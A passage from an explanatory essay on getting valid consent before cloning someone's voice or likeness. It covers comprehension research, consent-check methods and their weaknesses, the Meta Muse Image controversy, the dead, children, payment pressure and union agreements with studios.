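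Perrault and another colleague, McCullock, then gave 429 people a 71-word form with the option of reading more, as Perrault describes in Evans (2019), *Is ‘Informed Consent’ an Oxymoron?* Nobody chose to read more. Afterwards, 83 percent couldn't recall the risks and about a third didn't know how long the study would take. The form was for a harmless online survey, so people had little reason to remember the risks, but they could have read it in less than 20 seconds.

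A shorter form didn't help people facing a more serious decision either. Grady, Touloumi and colleagues (2017), in *A randomized trial comparing concise and standard consent forms*, studied 4,229 people with HIV who were considering a real treatment trial. Some clinics used the standard form and others used one almost 70 percent shorter. The median comprehension score was 13 out of 16 with both, so cutting most of the words at least didn't reduce understanding.

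The experiment by Emanuel and colleagues suggests that a consent form can be cut too far. Besides the 14-page form that beat the original, they tested a three-page form adapted from a template by the US drug regulator. Its readers scored 69.3 percent, which was statistically no better than the original. Both rewritten forms used words that an eleven-year-old could follow, and the 14-page one put risks in tables and clinic visits on a timeline. Of those who read the 14-page form, 68.2 percent could name the drug's most common risk, compared with 31.1 percent of those who read the original. People who read the three-page form more often wanted to know more about the trial's procedures.

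A review of older experiments also favours rewriting consent forms, though less strongly than its average result suggests. *Improving understanding in the research informed consent process* (Nishimura, Carey and colleagues, 2013) covers 54 attempts to raise comprehension, drawn from 39 randomized trials. Improved forms produced an average gain of 1.73 standard deviations. If that were typical, someone who would have scored in the middle of the group with the old form would outscore about 95 percent of that group with the new one.

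The review's scores for individual experiments are much less impressive. It gives the percentage of correct answers with and without the change for 21 revised forms, and the median gain is three percentage points. A few forms gained more than fifteen points and several gained nothing. Only 9 of the 22 experiments with forms found a statistically significant improvement. The large average probably comes from a few small studies with unusual results, so three points is a safer expectation for a company that only rewrites its terms.

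Cloning may do better than that because there is less to explain. The five answers in the table fit on one page, while researchers running a drug trial have to explain clinic visits, doses and dozens of possible side effects. But the page has to contain all five answers. Emanuel and colleagues point out that people who get a summary along with a full consent form routinely ignore the full form. A company that leaves the permanent licence out of its summary has in practice hidden it, even if the full terms include it.

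### Questions and conversation

Asking people questions seems to improve their understanding more than changing the text does. In *Informed Consent for Online Research* (2021), Geier, Adams and colleagues tested six versions of an online consent form on 576 people. The most interactive version, which broke up the text with brief questions, produced significantly better comprehension than any of the others.

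A 2024 follow-up, *Enhancing comprehension of online informed consent*, repeated the comparison with 749 American adults, most of them over 55. People understood more from the two versions that went page by page with embedded questions than from the original form, a short form, one at a fourth-grade reading level or one with special formatting. Those four didn't differ significantly from one another, so plain language showed no clear benefit unless people also had to answer questions.

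The gains may be somewhat inflated. If the embedded questions resembled the test at the end, people had already practised for it. The researchers also told participants the study was about consent forms, which probably made all of them read more carefully than usual. Even so, only 39.1 percent said they had read the whole form.

A company could go further and refuse to continue until the person gets the answers right. In the closest experiment in Nishimura and colleagues' review, from 1983, researchers asked 100 older volunteers to repeat a quiz, up to three times, if they got anything wrong. Scores were 89 percent with the repeats and 69 percent without. Scores were also about ten points higher in two smaller experiments where staff asked questions and supplied the correct answers, but with 24 and 32 participants, the difference could have been chance.

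The details of such a quiz matter a lot. Suppose Ana faces five questions with four options each. If she guesses, her chance of getting all five right is one in 1,024. Now suppose the page marks her wrong answers and gives her three attempts at the same questions. If she never picks the same wrong answer twice, she has a 3 in 4 chance on each question, and her chance of passing is:

(3/4)⁵ ≈ 0.24

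Nearly a quarter of people who click at random would pass the test. If the company writes new questions for each attempt, the figure falls to about 0.3 percent. At least one question should also ask the person to answer in her own words, since people do better when they can pick from a list. Software can now judge whether a sentence like "strangers can make it say whatever they want" is close enough to a correct answer.

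The pass mark should be five out of five, because a pass mark of four would let through someone who understands the payments but believes the company will replay her old recordings.

Talking to someone also improves understanding. In one experiment in the review, cancer patients who got a phone call from a nurse in addition to the usual consent procedure scored 83 percent, compared with 66 percent for patients who didn't get the call. The pooled gain across the six discussion experiments was about half a standard deviation, and three of them found a significant improvement. A company that pays a narrator $1,200 can afford a fifteen-minute call, but an app with millions of free users can't afford to call them all, so the quiz is its realistic choice.

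### Hearing the clone

Before Ana decides whether to consent, a voice company can play her a sample of her own clone saying something she would hate, such as a recommendation for a diet pill. This is very like letting patients try a drug's side effects before they decide, which a drug company can't do. If Ana knows the terms but hasn't pictured what they mean for her, hearing the sample would probably fix that within seconds.

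None of the experiments above tested this idea. The nearest evidence is on videos, slideshows and computer presentations, and it's discouraging. Nishimura and colleagues found a pooled gain of 0.30 standard deviations, which wasn't statistically significant. But those presentations delivered the same information as the form in another medium, while a sample of the clone would give Ana something the form can't.

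YouTube already shows people their avatar before they use it, but the purpose is to check that the likeness is good enough. Its first suggested line for the avatar is a cheerful one about flying above the clouds. Kaye notes that people react differently to the same facts when they are presented as gains or as losses, and a sample can sway a decision either way. The fairest test would play Ana a page of a novel in her cloned voice, then let her type the sentence she would least like to hear it say. If the company's filter blocked the sentence, she would also learn something about the filter.

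To show Ana what cloning means, the company has to clone her voice before she has consented to cloning. It can first ask for a smaller permission, to make one sample that only she will hear. ElevenLabs' instant method leaves the underlying model unchanged, so if Ana says no, the company can delete the recording and the sample and keep nothing. ElevenLabs' professional method relies on fine-tuning, so it is the wrong choice for a demonstration. Alternatively, the company could play Ana a clone of an employee's voice, though hearing a stranger sell diet pills would probably not bother her much.

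### Time to think

Some evidence supports a waiting period. According to Medical Xpress (2017), people in the HIV trial understood more at the clinics that mailed the consent forms in advance. The researchers assigned the long and short forms to clinics at random, but they don't seem to have done the same with the mailing, so better-organised clinics may have both mailed the forms and explained them well. Still, it's plausible that people understand more if they can read a form at home, talk to someone about it and come back with questions.

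A few days would also give Ana time to call her union or another narrator who has signed. The company could ask the five questions at the end of the wait, so that a right answer would show she still remembered the fact days after reading it.

A wait would be a nuisance for many ordinary customers, though. Someone who clones his own voice to fix a mistake in his podcast wants the result now, and since he alone will use the clone, he has less to think over. The delay should come before a customer lets strangers use the clone. ElevenLabs already makes sharing a clone in its library a separate, optional step. The company could let people make a clone in minutes but wait three days before letting them share it.

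## Checking that the person copied is the one who agreed

A quiz tests only the person who takes it, who may not be the person being copied. If Ana's former publisher has ten hours of her audiobooks and an email address in her name, he can answer all five questions correctly and tick the box. The company will then have good evidence that he understood the agreement, but no evidence that Ana did.

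Providers use four main methods to try to ensure that the person copied is the one who agreed. Roughly from weakest to strongest, they can assume that people agree unless they object, take the user's word that the person agreed, ask the person to read a statement aloud and compare her voice with the sample, or verify her identity live.

### Assuming that people agree

On 7 July 2026 Meta, which owns Instagram, launched an image generator called Muse Image. According to Axios' *Meta's new AI image maker draws fire over consent*, users could tag any adult's public Instagram account to put that person's likeness in a picture. Meta had switched this on for every public account. Fox 5 NY's *Meta Muse Image allows public Instagram photos to be used* (2026) quotes a Meta spokesperson's statement that private accounts and users under 18 were excluded. Meta did not notify people when strangers used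 their photos.

People who didn't want others using their Instagram photos in AI prompts could turn off two switches in the app's settings. But MacRumors warned in *Stop Others Using Your Instagram Photos in AI Prompts* (2026) that Meta was still rolling the switches out and that some readers might have to check back in a day or two. Until the switches appeared, those readers could refuse only by making their whole account private.

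The objections came within days. On 8 July, the talent agency CAA asked for "clear, documented consent" (Ray, 2026, *CAA Calls on Meta to Tighten Muse AI Likeness Protections*). The actors' union SAG-AFTRA told its members and all other Instagram users to opt out. It called anything short of "a clear and conspicuous opt-in" unacceptable (Bueno Rebolledo and Dey, *Meta scraps AI image feature days after launch following privacy backlash*). The actor Hannah Einbinder, the consumer group Public Citizen and the Australian MP Allegra Spender also complained.

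Meta first replied that the tool had protections against violent, sexual or defamatory images of real people. Those protections did not address consent, since a person may not have agreed to a flattering picture either. On 10 July, Meta said in an update to its announcement, *Introducing Muse Image* (2026), that it had meant to give people control over their public content, but that the tagging feature had "missed the mark" and was no longer available. Muse Image itself remains available, and users can still give it photographs to work from.

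Meta didn't mention the images people had already made. While the feature was running, Android Authority reported that opting out, or even making an account private, would not remove them. In late July, the law firm CMS wrote in *Meta's Muse image rollout shows why transparency matters in AI* (2026) that it was still uncertain what would happen to them.

A default like this has some merit. Strangers can already see a public account's photos, and Meta's examples were harmless, such as event invitations. If Meta had asked everyone to opt in, most people would have ignored the request, including many who wouldn't have minded.

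Silence can count as agreement. If the chair of a meeting asks whether anyone objects to finishing early and nobody speaks, they have all agreed, because everyone heard the question, knew what silence would mean and could object by raising a hand. Most Instagram users never knew they were being asked. Someone who went camping that week could have been included on Tuesday and removed on Friday without finding out, and a stranger might still have the pictures.

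Meta knew how to do better, because its Vibes video service notifies people when someone posts a video that includes them, according to the company's help page *How to create images and videos of yourself or others*. A notice after the fact isn't consent, but people at least learn there is something to object to. OpenAI's video app Sora had asked people to choose who could use their likeness.

### Taking the user's word

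An attestation is a user's statement, taken on trust, that the person shown or heard has given them permission. ElevenLabs asks users for one.

Attestation, in which the customer ticks a box to say they have permission, costs the provider almost nothing. It also suits some honest customers better than a stricter check would. For example, a studio may have a signed contract and forty hours of an actor's recordings while the actor is filming on another continent. The tick box probably also stops a few people who hadn't realised they needed permission, and it gives the provider grounds for closing an account later. But the provider asks only the customer, who is the person with a reason to lie. If the statement is false, the person copied never consented, and the attestation only lets the provider blame the customer.

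In March 2025 the consumer organisation Consumer Reports tested how easily a voice could be cloned without the speaker's consent, using existing audio of one of its employees and products from Descript, ElevenLabs, Lovo, PlayHT, Resemble AI and Speechify. According to its summary, *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?*, four of the six took no basic steps to stop unauthorised cloning. Those four, ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo, asked users only to tick a box or do something similar, IT Brew (2025) reported.

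Some news reports put the number at five because they count products whose safeguards the testers easily bypassed. Resemble AI required a live recording, which Consumer Reports defeated without much trouble. Descript required a spoken consent statement, which NBC Miami called somewhat effective, while IT Brew reported that it was also easy to bypass. Both outlets agree that it was better than a tick box.

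By July 2026 Speechify was also asking people to read out a script. Law students at UCLA tested it for the Consumer Federation of America's *Draft Complaint* (2026), which is addressed to the Federal Trade Commission and state attorneys general. They found that Speechify didn't check whether the recording matched the script. They then ticked a single box, on an account that needed only an email address, and cloned the voices of a private individual and a public figure. The complaint is advocacy, but anyone with an account could repeat the test. It argues that the script is deceptive because it makes people think the company checks for consent. That seems right, and a tick box alone would at least not give that impression.

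Most services that recreate the dead also rely on attestation. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *Beloved Afterlives*, read the public pages of 93 services, most of them for memorials or for simulating a particular person. Fifty-three relied on the uploader's word, and only 11 described any identity verification. Fourteen centred on people who record themselves while alive, three relied on contracts with businesses, and 12 were unclear. Seventeen of the 93 were for pets, which can't give permission. Shi and DiFranzo didn't open accounts, so some services may have checks that they don't advertise.

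### Matching a spoken statement to the sample

A provider can instead ask the person copied to say that she agrees. It shows her a sentence that she can't have recorded before, and speech-recognition software checks that she read the right words. Other software then turns her statement and the sample into speaker embeddings and scores how alike they are. If the score is above a set threshold, the provider accepts that the same person is speaking in both recordings.

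This is much better evidence than a ticked box because it involves the person copied. HeyGen uses a version of it for avatars, and according to *HeyGen Voice* (2026) the company also requires verified consent from anyone whose voice it clones. PatientDesk AI, which makes Turkish voices for telephone assistants, uses the method only for its higher-quality professional clones. These require a live reading, a speaker match and separate consent to the biometric comparison, while an instant clone requires only the user's statement (Saygili, Kaplaner and colleagues, *Alania-2*, 2026). Asking for separate consent makes sense, since the comparison also uses the person's voice. The two tiers are harder to defend, because Ana's instant clone would sound a little less like her but could say all the same things.

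Matching also works worst for voice actors, who have the most to lose. Kato (2026), in *A Geometry-Limited Identification Floor and Its Consequences for Voice-Clone Attribution*, cites a test of ten voice actors who each performed the same text in five character styles. The software's equal error rate was 2.60 percent when both recordings were in the same style and 25.10 percent when the styles differed. This is the error rate at the threshold where the software rejects true matches at the same rate as it accepts false ones. On a standard collection of celebrity speech, the same software's equal error rate was 0.81 percent.

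Suppose Ana reads the consent statement in her own voice, but the voice sample is her performance of an elderly wizard. At that threshold, the software would reject about a quarter of honest narrators in her position and accept about a quarter of impostors.

Voice matching is also less accurate when the recordings come from different sessions. Kato tried to identify 1,168 Japanese voice actors from their recordings, and the best combination of software named the wrong actor about 2.6 percent of the time. When the recordings came from separate sessions, the error was still 13.0 percent after every correction Kato tried. A consent check should do better than this, because comparing two recordings is easier than picking one actor out of 1,168. But a provider that compares today's statement with a ten-year-old audiobook shouldn't expect the accuracy advertised in a product brochure.

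The simplest fix is to record the consent statement and the voice sample together, in the same speaking style. Current systems can copy a voice from a few seconds of audio, so the statement could even be the sample, and no one would need to check that the two voices match.

A stored statement can also protect the provider. Kato describes a company that clones one actor with permission and then faces a claim from another actor whom the clone happens to resemble. The company could answer by producing the first actor's recorded consent.

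### Verifying identity live

A matched statement shows that the person whose voice is in the sample agreed, but not who that person is. To establish that, Ana would have to join a video call and show her passport. An employee or a program would compare her face with the photograph, she would read the statement, and software would compare her voice with the sample. The face comparison links her to the name in the passport, and the voice comparison links her to the sample. Without the voice comparison, the company would know who Ana is but not whether the sample is of her voice.

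Verifying the user's identity is different from checking that the person being copied has agreed, and companies can easily confuse the two. The Consumer Federation of America complains that nothing links a Speechify account to a real person, so victims have nobody to pursue. Checking the user's passport would help with that and would probably deter some fraudsters, but it wouldn't show that the person being copied had agreed. Ana's former publisher, for example, could pass a passport check without having her consent.

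Live verification takes more time and money than a tick box, excludes people without documents, and requires someone who only wanted to license her voice to hand over both her passport details and a face scan. A determined impostor can still defeat it, though with more effort, and it can't show whether the person on the call wanted to be there.

A full identity check would be excessive for a man cloning his own voice to correct a podcast, where a statement recorded with the sample is enough. It seems reasonable for a clone that strangers will rent, and the company that offers Ana $1,200 will probably need her bank details to pay her anyway.

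### What a check gains and costs

Suppose a provider receives 100,000 uploads a year, and in 2,000 of them (2 percent) the person copied hasn't agreed. The provider's check stops 95 percent of these unauthorised uploads and wrongly rejects 3 percent of the 98,000 legitimate ones. For comparison, assume that attestation alone stops nobody, which slightly understates its effect.

| | Attestation alone | With the check |
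|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised clones made | 2,000 | 100 |
| Legitimate customers rejected | 0 | 2,940 |
| Clones made in total | 100,000 | 95,160 |
| Unauthorised share of clones made | 2% | about 0.1% |

The check prevents 1,900 unauthorised clones but also rejects 2,940 legitimate customers, about three for every two impostors. A sales manager would notice those customers' anger long before the benefit to people who never learn that anyone tried to copy them. This may partly explain why tick boxes are so common.

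Wrongly rejecting a customer does less harm than allowing an unauthorised clone. The rejected customer loses an afternoon and can try again, while a person copied without permission may lose work, money or their reputation. The check is worth having if stopping one unauthorised clone matters at least as much as sparing about one and a half customers that inconvenience.

If everyone who fails gets one more attempt, and the attempts are independent, the number of rejected legitimate customers falls from 2,940 to about 88. But another 95 impostors get through, which nearly doubles the number of unauthorised clones to 195. In practice the attempts won't be independent, because a customer whose voice the software handles badly will have the same voice on the second attempt. A person should review second attempts, or the provider should use a different kind of check.

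The provider also doesn't know that the unauthorised share is 2 percent. If it were 0.1 percent, the same check would stop 95 impostors and reject 2,997 legitimate customers, so about 97 percent of the people it rejected would be legitimate. Staff who review rejections would soon get used to overturning them. The 95 percent detection rate is also uncertain, because impostors learn, and a check tested on last year's attempts may stop fewer of this year's.

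### Children

An account's age limit protects the account holder but not the other people in their photographs. Meta excluded under-18s from Muse Image's tagging, but many adults have public accounts with many photographs of their children.

Parents can consent to a child's medical treatment, and doctors and researchers often ask an older child for her own agreement as well, called assent. The parent's authority is easiest to justify when the decision can't wait. A ten-year-old with appendicitis can't put off the operation until she is eighteen, but an advertiser who wants to clone a child's voice can wait or use another voice. A parent who is paid for the copy also has a reason to agree that has nothing to do with the child's interests.

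Some replicas of children are still reasonable. A film company might use a replica of a child actor's voice to repair a few lines spoiled by traffic noise, with her parents' permission and her own. For anything longer-lasting, providers should treat a parent's permission as temporary. They should verify that the adult is the parent, ask the child, and stop using the replica when she turns eighteen unless she agrees to it. A ten-year-old can understand that other people will be able to make the replica say things she never said, and if she hates the idea, the provider normally shouldn't make it.

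### The dead

Consent is clearest when the person copied gave it before dying. Michael Bommer, who had terminal cancer, recorded 300 phrases and answered questions about his life so that the company Eternos could build an interactive version of him, as Shi and DiFranzo recount. A German newspaper reported that his wife would own it and could decide whether to delete it. She wasn't sure she would use it at all, and Bommer couldn't consent on her behalf to living with it.

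Far more often, the person left no instructions. In March 2024, synthetic videos of the late Chinese celebrity Qiao Renliang circulated online, including one that showed him greeting his fans. His father objected that nobody had consulted the family, and he asked for the videos to be removed. According to later reports they were taken down, though Shi and DiFranzo couldn't confirm that they were gone everywhere.

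If Qiao's family had sold a licence instead, the videos might have been lawful, but he still wouldn't have consented to them, and only he could have. An estate's permission is a licence to use whatever rights the law lets it inherit. If the dead person left clear wishes, an executor who follows them is carrying out that person's decision. Otherwise the family is guessing, perhaps very well. Joshua Barbeau knew his fiancée Jessica Pereira well enough to build a text simulation of her from her old messages, but Shi and DiFranzo found no public record that she had authorised it.

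Philosophers disagree about whether the dead can be harmed, and so about whether their consent still matters or only their family's feelings do. But most people expect others to respect their wills, and a person might care more about what her voice says after her death than about who gets her furniture. A careful provider should therefore first ask for evidence of what the dead person wanted, and refuse if it suggests she would have said no. An estate's permission should be required in addition to that evidence and can't replace missing consent, but its refusal should usually be enough to stop a replica.

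Relatives also disagree with one another. Shi and DiFranzo propose that a service should identify which people may ask for notice, review, correction or removal, without giving each of them an equal veto. Of the 53 services in their audit that memorialise or simulate dead people, 49 gave little public information about how to object.

### People losing their voices

A check that requires people to read a consent statement aloud would reject some of those who gain most from a voice clone. Someone losing her speech to illness can use a clone to keep talking to her family in something like her own voice. She can record the statement along with her voice samples if she plans ahead, but if she has already lost her voice, she may have only old videos and voicemails.

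A woman who has lost only her speech can still decide whether to consent, and the provider shouldn't treat her as lacking capacity. It could check her passport, then have her answer the comprehension questions on a video call by typing or using an eye-tracking device. A speech therapist could confirm that the answers are hers. The provider shouldn't accept a tick from her husband, however devoted he is, when it could ask her.

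The software may also work poorly for people who speak differently. Deaf and hard-of-hearing participants in *Seeing the Voice, Preserving the Self* (2026), a study on designing synthetic speech with them, worried about being misrepresented and about others cloning their voices without consent. They wanted explicit consent mechanisms and accountability for misuse. If the software can't transcribe what they say, a spoken statement would work poorly for many of them, so a provider should also accept a statement in sign language or writing, checked by a person.

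If an illness is likely to affect a patient's judgement as well as her speech, the provider should ask for her consent while she can still weigh the decision. It should also ask her then who may use the copy of her voice, and who may switch it off, once she can no longer decide for herself.

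## Whether the person was free to refuse

Even a live identity check can't show why Ana agreed. She may be behind on her rent, or her publisher may have told her to say yes. Some kinds of pressure make consent invalid, while others leave it valid but make the deal unfair.

Coercion means getting someone to agree by threatening to make her worse off than she is entitled to be. Suppose a publisher owes Ana $3,000 for a finished audiobook and won't pay until she lets it clone her voice. She may understand the terms perfectly, but her consent is invalid because the publisher got it by withholding money it already owed her.

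Undue inducement is an offer so attractive that it distorts the person's judgement. Ambuehl (2024), in *An experimental test of whether financial incentives constitute undue inducement in decision-making*, adds the condition that someone thinking clearly would have turned the offer down. Suppose a company offers Ana $20,000 for permanent, unlimited rights to her voice, and she is so busy planning how to spend it that she misses the word "permanent". Her consent is defective if the money stopped her from weighing the risks, but not if she weighed them and decided that $20,000 was enough.

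Exploitation means taking unfair advantage of someone's weak position, usually by paying too little. A company that knows Ana is behind on her rent might offer $50 for a clone that it expects to earn $5,000. She understands the deal and is $50 better off, so her consent can be valid even though the deal is unfair. The company may use the clone but owes her more money, whereas the coercive publisher has to stop using its clone.

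### Whether payment blinds people to risk

Many countries limit what researchers can pay trial participants, partly because ethicists fear that large sums make people ignore the risks. *Effectiveness and ethics of incentives for research participation* (Halpern, Volpp and colleagues, 2021) tested whether they do by randomly varying the payment offered to patients who were deciding whether to join one of two real trials. One compared ways of quitting smoking, and the other tested a programme to get hospital patients walking.

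In the smoking trial, 21.8 percent of the 216 patients offered no payment agreed to take part, compared with 35.9 percent of those offered $200 and 47.1 percent of those offered $500. In the walking trial, payments of $100 and $300 made no significant difference.

The smoking result shows that money persuades people, but not that it distorts their judgement. If payment distorted judgement, the risks people saw in the trial would put them off less as the payment rose. Halpern and colleagues found no evidence of this in either trial. Payment also had no significant effect on how long people spent on the risk sections of the form or how well they understood the trial, and it did not attract poorer patients more strongly than richer ones.

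Ambuehl found that money biases the information people choose. The experiment offered 671 American undergraduates either $3 or $30 to eat whole insects. Before deciding, some chose between a video in favour of eating insects and one against. The larger payment raised the share who chose the video in favour from 81.2 to 88.7 percent.

The students then had to look at, touch and smell the insects and name the lowest payment they would now accept. By that measure, about a fifth of the choices at $3 were mistakes, compared with just under a tenth at $30. A stricter analysis found that the larger payment increased people's losses as well as their gains, but never in a way that justified allowing the deal at $3 and banning it at $30. Ambuehl points out that even a rational person would look harder for reasons to say yes when the pay is higher, because they would lose less by wrongly accepting and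 miss out on more by wrongly refusing.

$1,200 probably won't stop Ana from seeing the risks of a clone. But within minutes the students found out what they had agreed to, while Ana might not find out for years. Ambuehl's conclusion also covers only deals that would be acceptable at a low price, and there is usually no ethics review to check whether a voice licence meets that condition.

### Performers who need the money

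A performer who is short of money may see every risk clearly and sign anyway. *The ethical permissibility of financial incentives* argues that a payment can undermine voluntariness simply by being irresistible to people who don't want to take part. It predicts that large payments will disproportionately attract poor people and recommends keeping incentives small. Halpern and colleagues' results are evidence against that prediction, at least for payments up to $500.

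Keeping payments small seems like the wrong way to protect people's freedom to refuse cloning. If a rule cut Ana's fee from $1,200 to $200, she would still be behind on her rent and the company would keep the difference. *Ethical considerations around volunteer payments in a malaria human infection study*, about research in Kenya, describes how people with unmet needs may find an offer hard to refuse, but also how researchers who pay them too little risk exploiting them.

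Need alone doesn't invalidate consent. A patient with only one available treatment has no good alternative, but her consent to it is still valid. It matters more whether the company created the pressure or added to it, for example by telling Ana that the offer expires at midnight. The company should pay her a fair price, drop the deadline, and make sure she won't lose other work if she refuses.

Payment can also tempt people to hide relevant facts. *Human infection challenge studies in endemic settings and/or low-income and middle-income countries* mentions volunteers who might conceal their medical history to qualify. A narrator might similarly hide that she has already sold exclusive rights to her voice. The company can ask her about this and check her answer, without paying her less.

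### What the unions won

Ana can accept the company's terms or refuse them, but she is unlikely to get them changed. American screen actors changed theirs by refusing together. In 2023 their union, SAG-AFTRA, struck the Hollywood studios for 118 days, partly over replicas. Its chief negotiator, Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, said the studios wanted to scan background actors, pay them for one day and own the scans "for the rest of eternity", according to The Express Tribune. The studios disputed this. Members approved the resulting agreement that December with 78 percent in favour, according to the Authors Guild's *SAG-AFTRA Agreement Establishes Important AI Safeguards*.

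Video game performers then held their own 11-month strike. In July 2025, 95 percent of those who voted approved a new contract, according to The Star's *Video game performers approve contract to officially end nearly yearlong strike* (2025). The film and television agreement came up for renewal in 2026, and 91.4 percent voted for the new version, Screen Daily reports.

The table compares the main terms. The 2023 terms come from SAG-AFTRA's *Digital Replicas 101* and *A.I. Digital Replicas* (2024), the video game terms from Slator's *Voice Actors to Vote on New Video Game Agreement* and Frankfurt Kurnit's *Inside the New SAG-AFTRA Interactive Media Agreement*, and the latest terms from the Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026).

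| | Film and television, 2023 | Video games, 2025 | Film and television, from July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consent | The actor signs separately, next to a reasonably specific description of the use. Producers usually give 48 hours' notice of a scan. | The performer signs separately. The description covers any speech the game will generate live, and content such as slurs. | The 2023 rules also cover replicas that producers make from existing footage without a scan. Dubbing into other languages needs consent for films that start shooting from July 2027. |
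| Pay | Producers pay for the days the actor would have worked, plus residuals (payments for later showings). | Employers pay one session fee for every 300 generated lines of about ten words. | Producers also owe at least the daily minimum, and residuals where they apply, for replicas they didn't create themselves. |
| Reuse | Each new project needs new consent, except for named projects, such as a trilogy, that the actor is also working on. | Later games need new consent, except within a planned franchise. | A producer who transfers a replica stays responsible for it unless the union approves the new owner, who must accept the same duties. |
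| Strikes | Producers can still use a replica to the extent that the actor agreed before the strike. | Consent lapses, except for live speech already built into a game. | Producers can't use a replica where they need consent and the actor could refuse to work. |

The pay rules protect the freedom to refuse as much as the consent rules do. Suppose an actor works for two days and her replica appears in scenes that would have taken her three more days. Under the 2023 terms, the producer generally owes her for all five days, unless her salary already covered the extra work. The replica saves the producer little in wages, so an actor who refuses one isn't much more expensive to hire. The video game formula doesn't apply to audiobooks, but if it did, Ana would earn thirty session fees when a clone read a 90,000-word novel.

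The strike rule closes a gap in the 2023 agreement. An actor who had agreed to a replica could stop working during a strike, but the studio could keep using the replica on the terms she had accepted. Each actor's earlier consent therefore weakened the actors' ability to refuse as a group.

These agreements cover only union work. SAG-AFTRA reported in 2022 that the non-union replica contracts it had seen were often irrevocable and perpetual. They typically gave performers no say over individual uses and no further payment, however widely the replica was used. If Ana's offer isn't a union contract, she has to negotiate any such protections herself.

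### Whether an employer can insist

A producer may refuse to hire an actor who won't agree to a replica, according to SAG-AFTRA's *A.I. Consent* (2024). It adds that producers were already making scans a condition of work before the 2023 agreement, but less openly. Under the agreement, actors at least find out before they take the job. Some background actors have complained that they had to be scanned to work, and MEAWW's *Why are actors against using AI?* lists the film *Captain America: Brave New World* and the Netflix series *The Residence* among the productions that allegedly scanned them.

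Shaan Sharma, a member of the union's national board, voted against the deal for this reason. "Consent at the time of employment isn't consent," he told the Los Angeles Times. "It's coercion" (*SAG-AFTRA leaders defend AI protections*, 2023). Crabtree-Ireland replied that the protections weren't perfect but were the best the union could get, and that a longer strike wouldn't have stopped AI.

Sharma's word is probably too strong under the definition above. An actor isn't normally entitled to a part she hasn't been given yet, so a studio that withholds it hasn't made her worse off than she should be. But if every studio makes the same demand, she can refuse only by leaving the profession, and her signature is then weak evidence of what she wants.

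The agreements reduce this problem by separating the decisions. A studio can require an actor to agree to a replica for the film they're being hired for, but in most cases it has to ask about other projects later, when the actor can say no without losing the first job. The video game agreement does much the same for future games. The 2026 film terms also require producers to have an "articulable business reason" for asking to scan someone, but producers don't have to volunteer the reason, so an actor who wants to know it has to ask.

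Someone who already has the job faces more pressure to agree. Suppose a company asks its safety trainer to film herself for an avatar that will present all its future courses. If her manager hints that she will lose her job unless she agrees, that looks like coercion, even where the law would let the company dismiss her. She took the job to give training, and she can reasonably expect to keep it without letting the company copy her face.

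A trainer may also agree without any threat, because she doesn't want to seem difficult or assumes the decision is already made. The company could offer to use a stock avatar instead before she has to ask. Someone other than her manager should collect the answers, and the manager shouldn't learn who refused. If all forty trainers say yes, the company should consider whether they felt able to say no.

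### Renting a face to short dramas

Some Chinese platforms let people license their faces for advertisements and AI-generated microdramas (serials of very short episodes made for phones). In *Rent your face for AI dramas?*, Li (2026) explains that applicants upload photographs, verify their identity, set a price and sign an agreement that specifies the uses they accept. An ordinary person's face can cost about 100 yuan ($15) for one short video, while some professional actors ask for as much as 10,000 yuan.

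On paper, this is better than most click-through consent, because the platform checks who is agreeing and lets them choose the content. People can also refuse. Xiao Lin, a 25-year-old whom Li interviewed, considered applying but decided against it because of security concerns.

At $15 a video, a person would need 80 sales to earn the $1,200 in Ana's offer. Sixth Tone's *Chinese Users Find Little Money in ‘Selling’ Their Faces to AI* (2026) reports that the platforms promise high incomes but users see few gains. Exaggerating the earnings undermines consent in a different way from paying badly, because someone who expected $1,500 from an advertisement has been misled about what she was agreeing to, whereas someone who accepts $15 with accurate information has made a poor deal.

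The practice has begun to spread beyond China. In November 2026 a microdrama startup licensed an actor's likeness to generate episodes without the actor on set, according to gen-ai.news' *Is selling an AI version of your face to this microdrama startup* (2026). The new Hollywood agreement offers little help, because member studios that make microdramas now can negotiate rates individually and many of the usual terms don't apply. The union can ask for talks once a studio makes them on more than an experimental basis.

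### The British campaign for personality rights

British performers want a legal right that doesn't depend on a union contract. On 30 November 2026 their union, Equity, published an open letter to the Culture Secretary, Lisa Nandy, signed by Cate Blanchett, Ian McKellen and Kate Winslet, among others. More than 6,000 people had signed (Bryant, 2026, *Cate Blanchett, Ian McKellen, Kate Winslet and More Urge UK Government*). The petition, Megaphone UK's *Protect Performers*, asks for "personality rights" that would let anyone, famous or not, prevent malicious replicas of their voice, mannerisms, movements and likeness.

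The petitioners exaggerate when they say that there are currently no protections, since they also complain that the authorities don't enforce existing copyright and data-protection law. But a right over the voice itself would still help performers like Ana, whose old publishers may own the copyright in their recordings.

Personality rights would give less protection to a performer who agreed under pressure. SAG-AFTRA noted in 2022 that US rights of publicity give performers no remedy once they have signed those rights away. A British right would have the same weakness unless the law also limited what performers could sign away, as some US states now do.

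### Effects on other performers

When a narrator licenses her voice, she also affects narrators who refuse to license theirs. A narrator who works for half the usual fee can undercut only a few colleagues, because her recording hours are limited. Voice clones don't have that limit. If twenty narrators license their voices, the clones could read every gardening book published this year, and a publisher could easily do without a twenty-first narrator. She would still be free to refuse, but she would lose more by refusing than the first narrator would have.

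Evidence for this effect is thin so far. Li and Li (2026) report in *AI opens new creative doors, raises new concerns across China’s screen industry* that many Chinese short-drama actors are finding work increasingly scarce as AI dramas spread. One popular AI series has a team of three people. But producers can also invent faces that belong to nobody. Crabtree-Ireland says in TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA’s New AI Protections* that replicas and these synthetic performers differ little in what they can do. Where producers can use synthetic performers freely, Ana's refusal would do little to protect her colleagues.

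Unions have therefore tried to restrict synthetic performers too. Under the 2026 film agreement, a producer who wants one in a human role must show that it brings "significant additional value", even compared with a replica of a real actor. The agreement doesn't define the phrase. In advertising, a 2025 contract requires a producer who uses a synthetic performer alongside a human lead to pay one and a half session fees, plus pension and health contributions (DLA Piper, 2025). The film studios rejected a similar charge.

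Harm to other narrators doesn't make Ana's consent invalid, because she doesn't need their permission to license her own voice. That harm may still be a good reason to regulate the deals.

### Whether barring these deals is paternalist

A rule is paternalist if it overrides a person's choice for her own good. Banning voice licences to protect narrators from their own choices would be paternalist, and it would cost Ana $1,200. It would most hurt narrators who had already lost work to AI and had little else to sell. Ambuehl similarly argues that if money doesn't distort people's decisions much, limits on payment just leave them underpaid.

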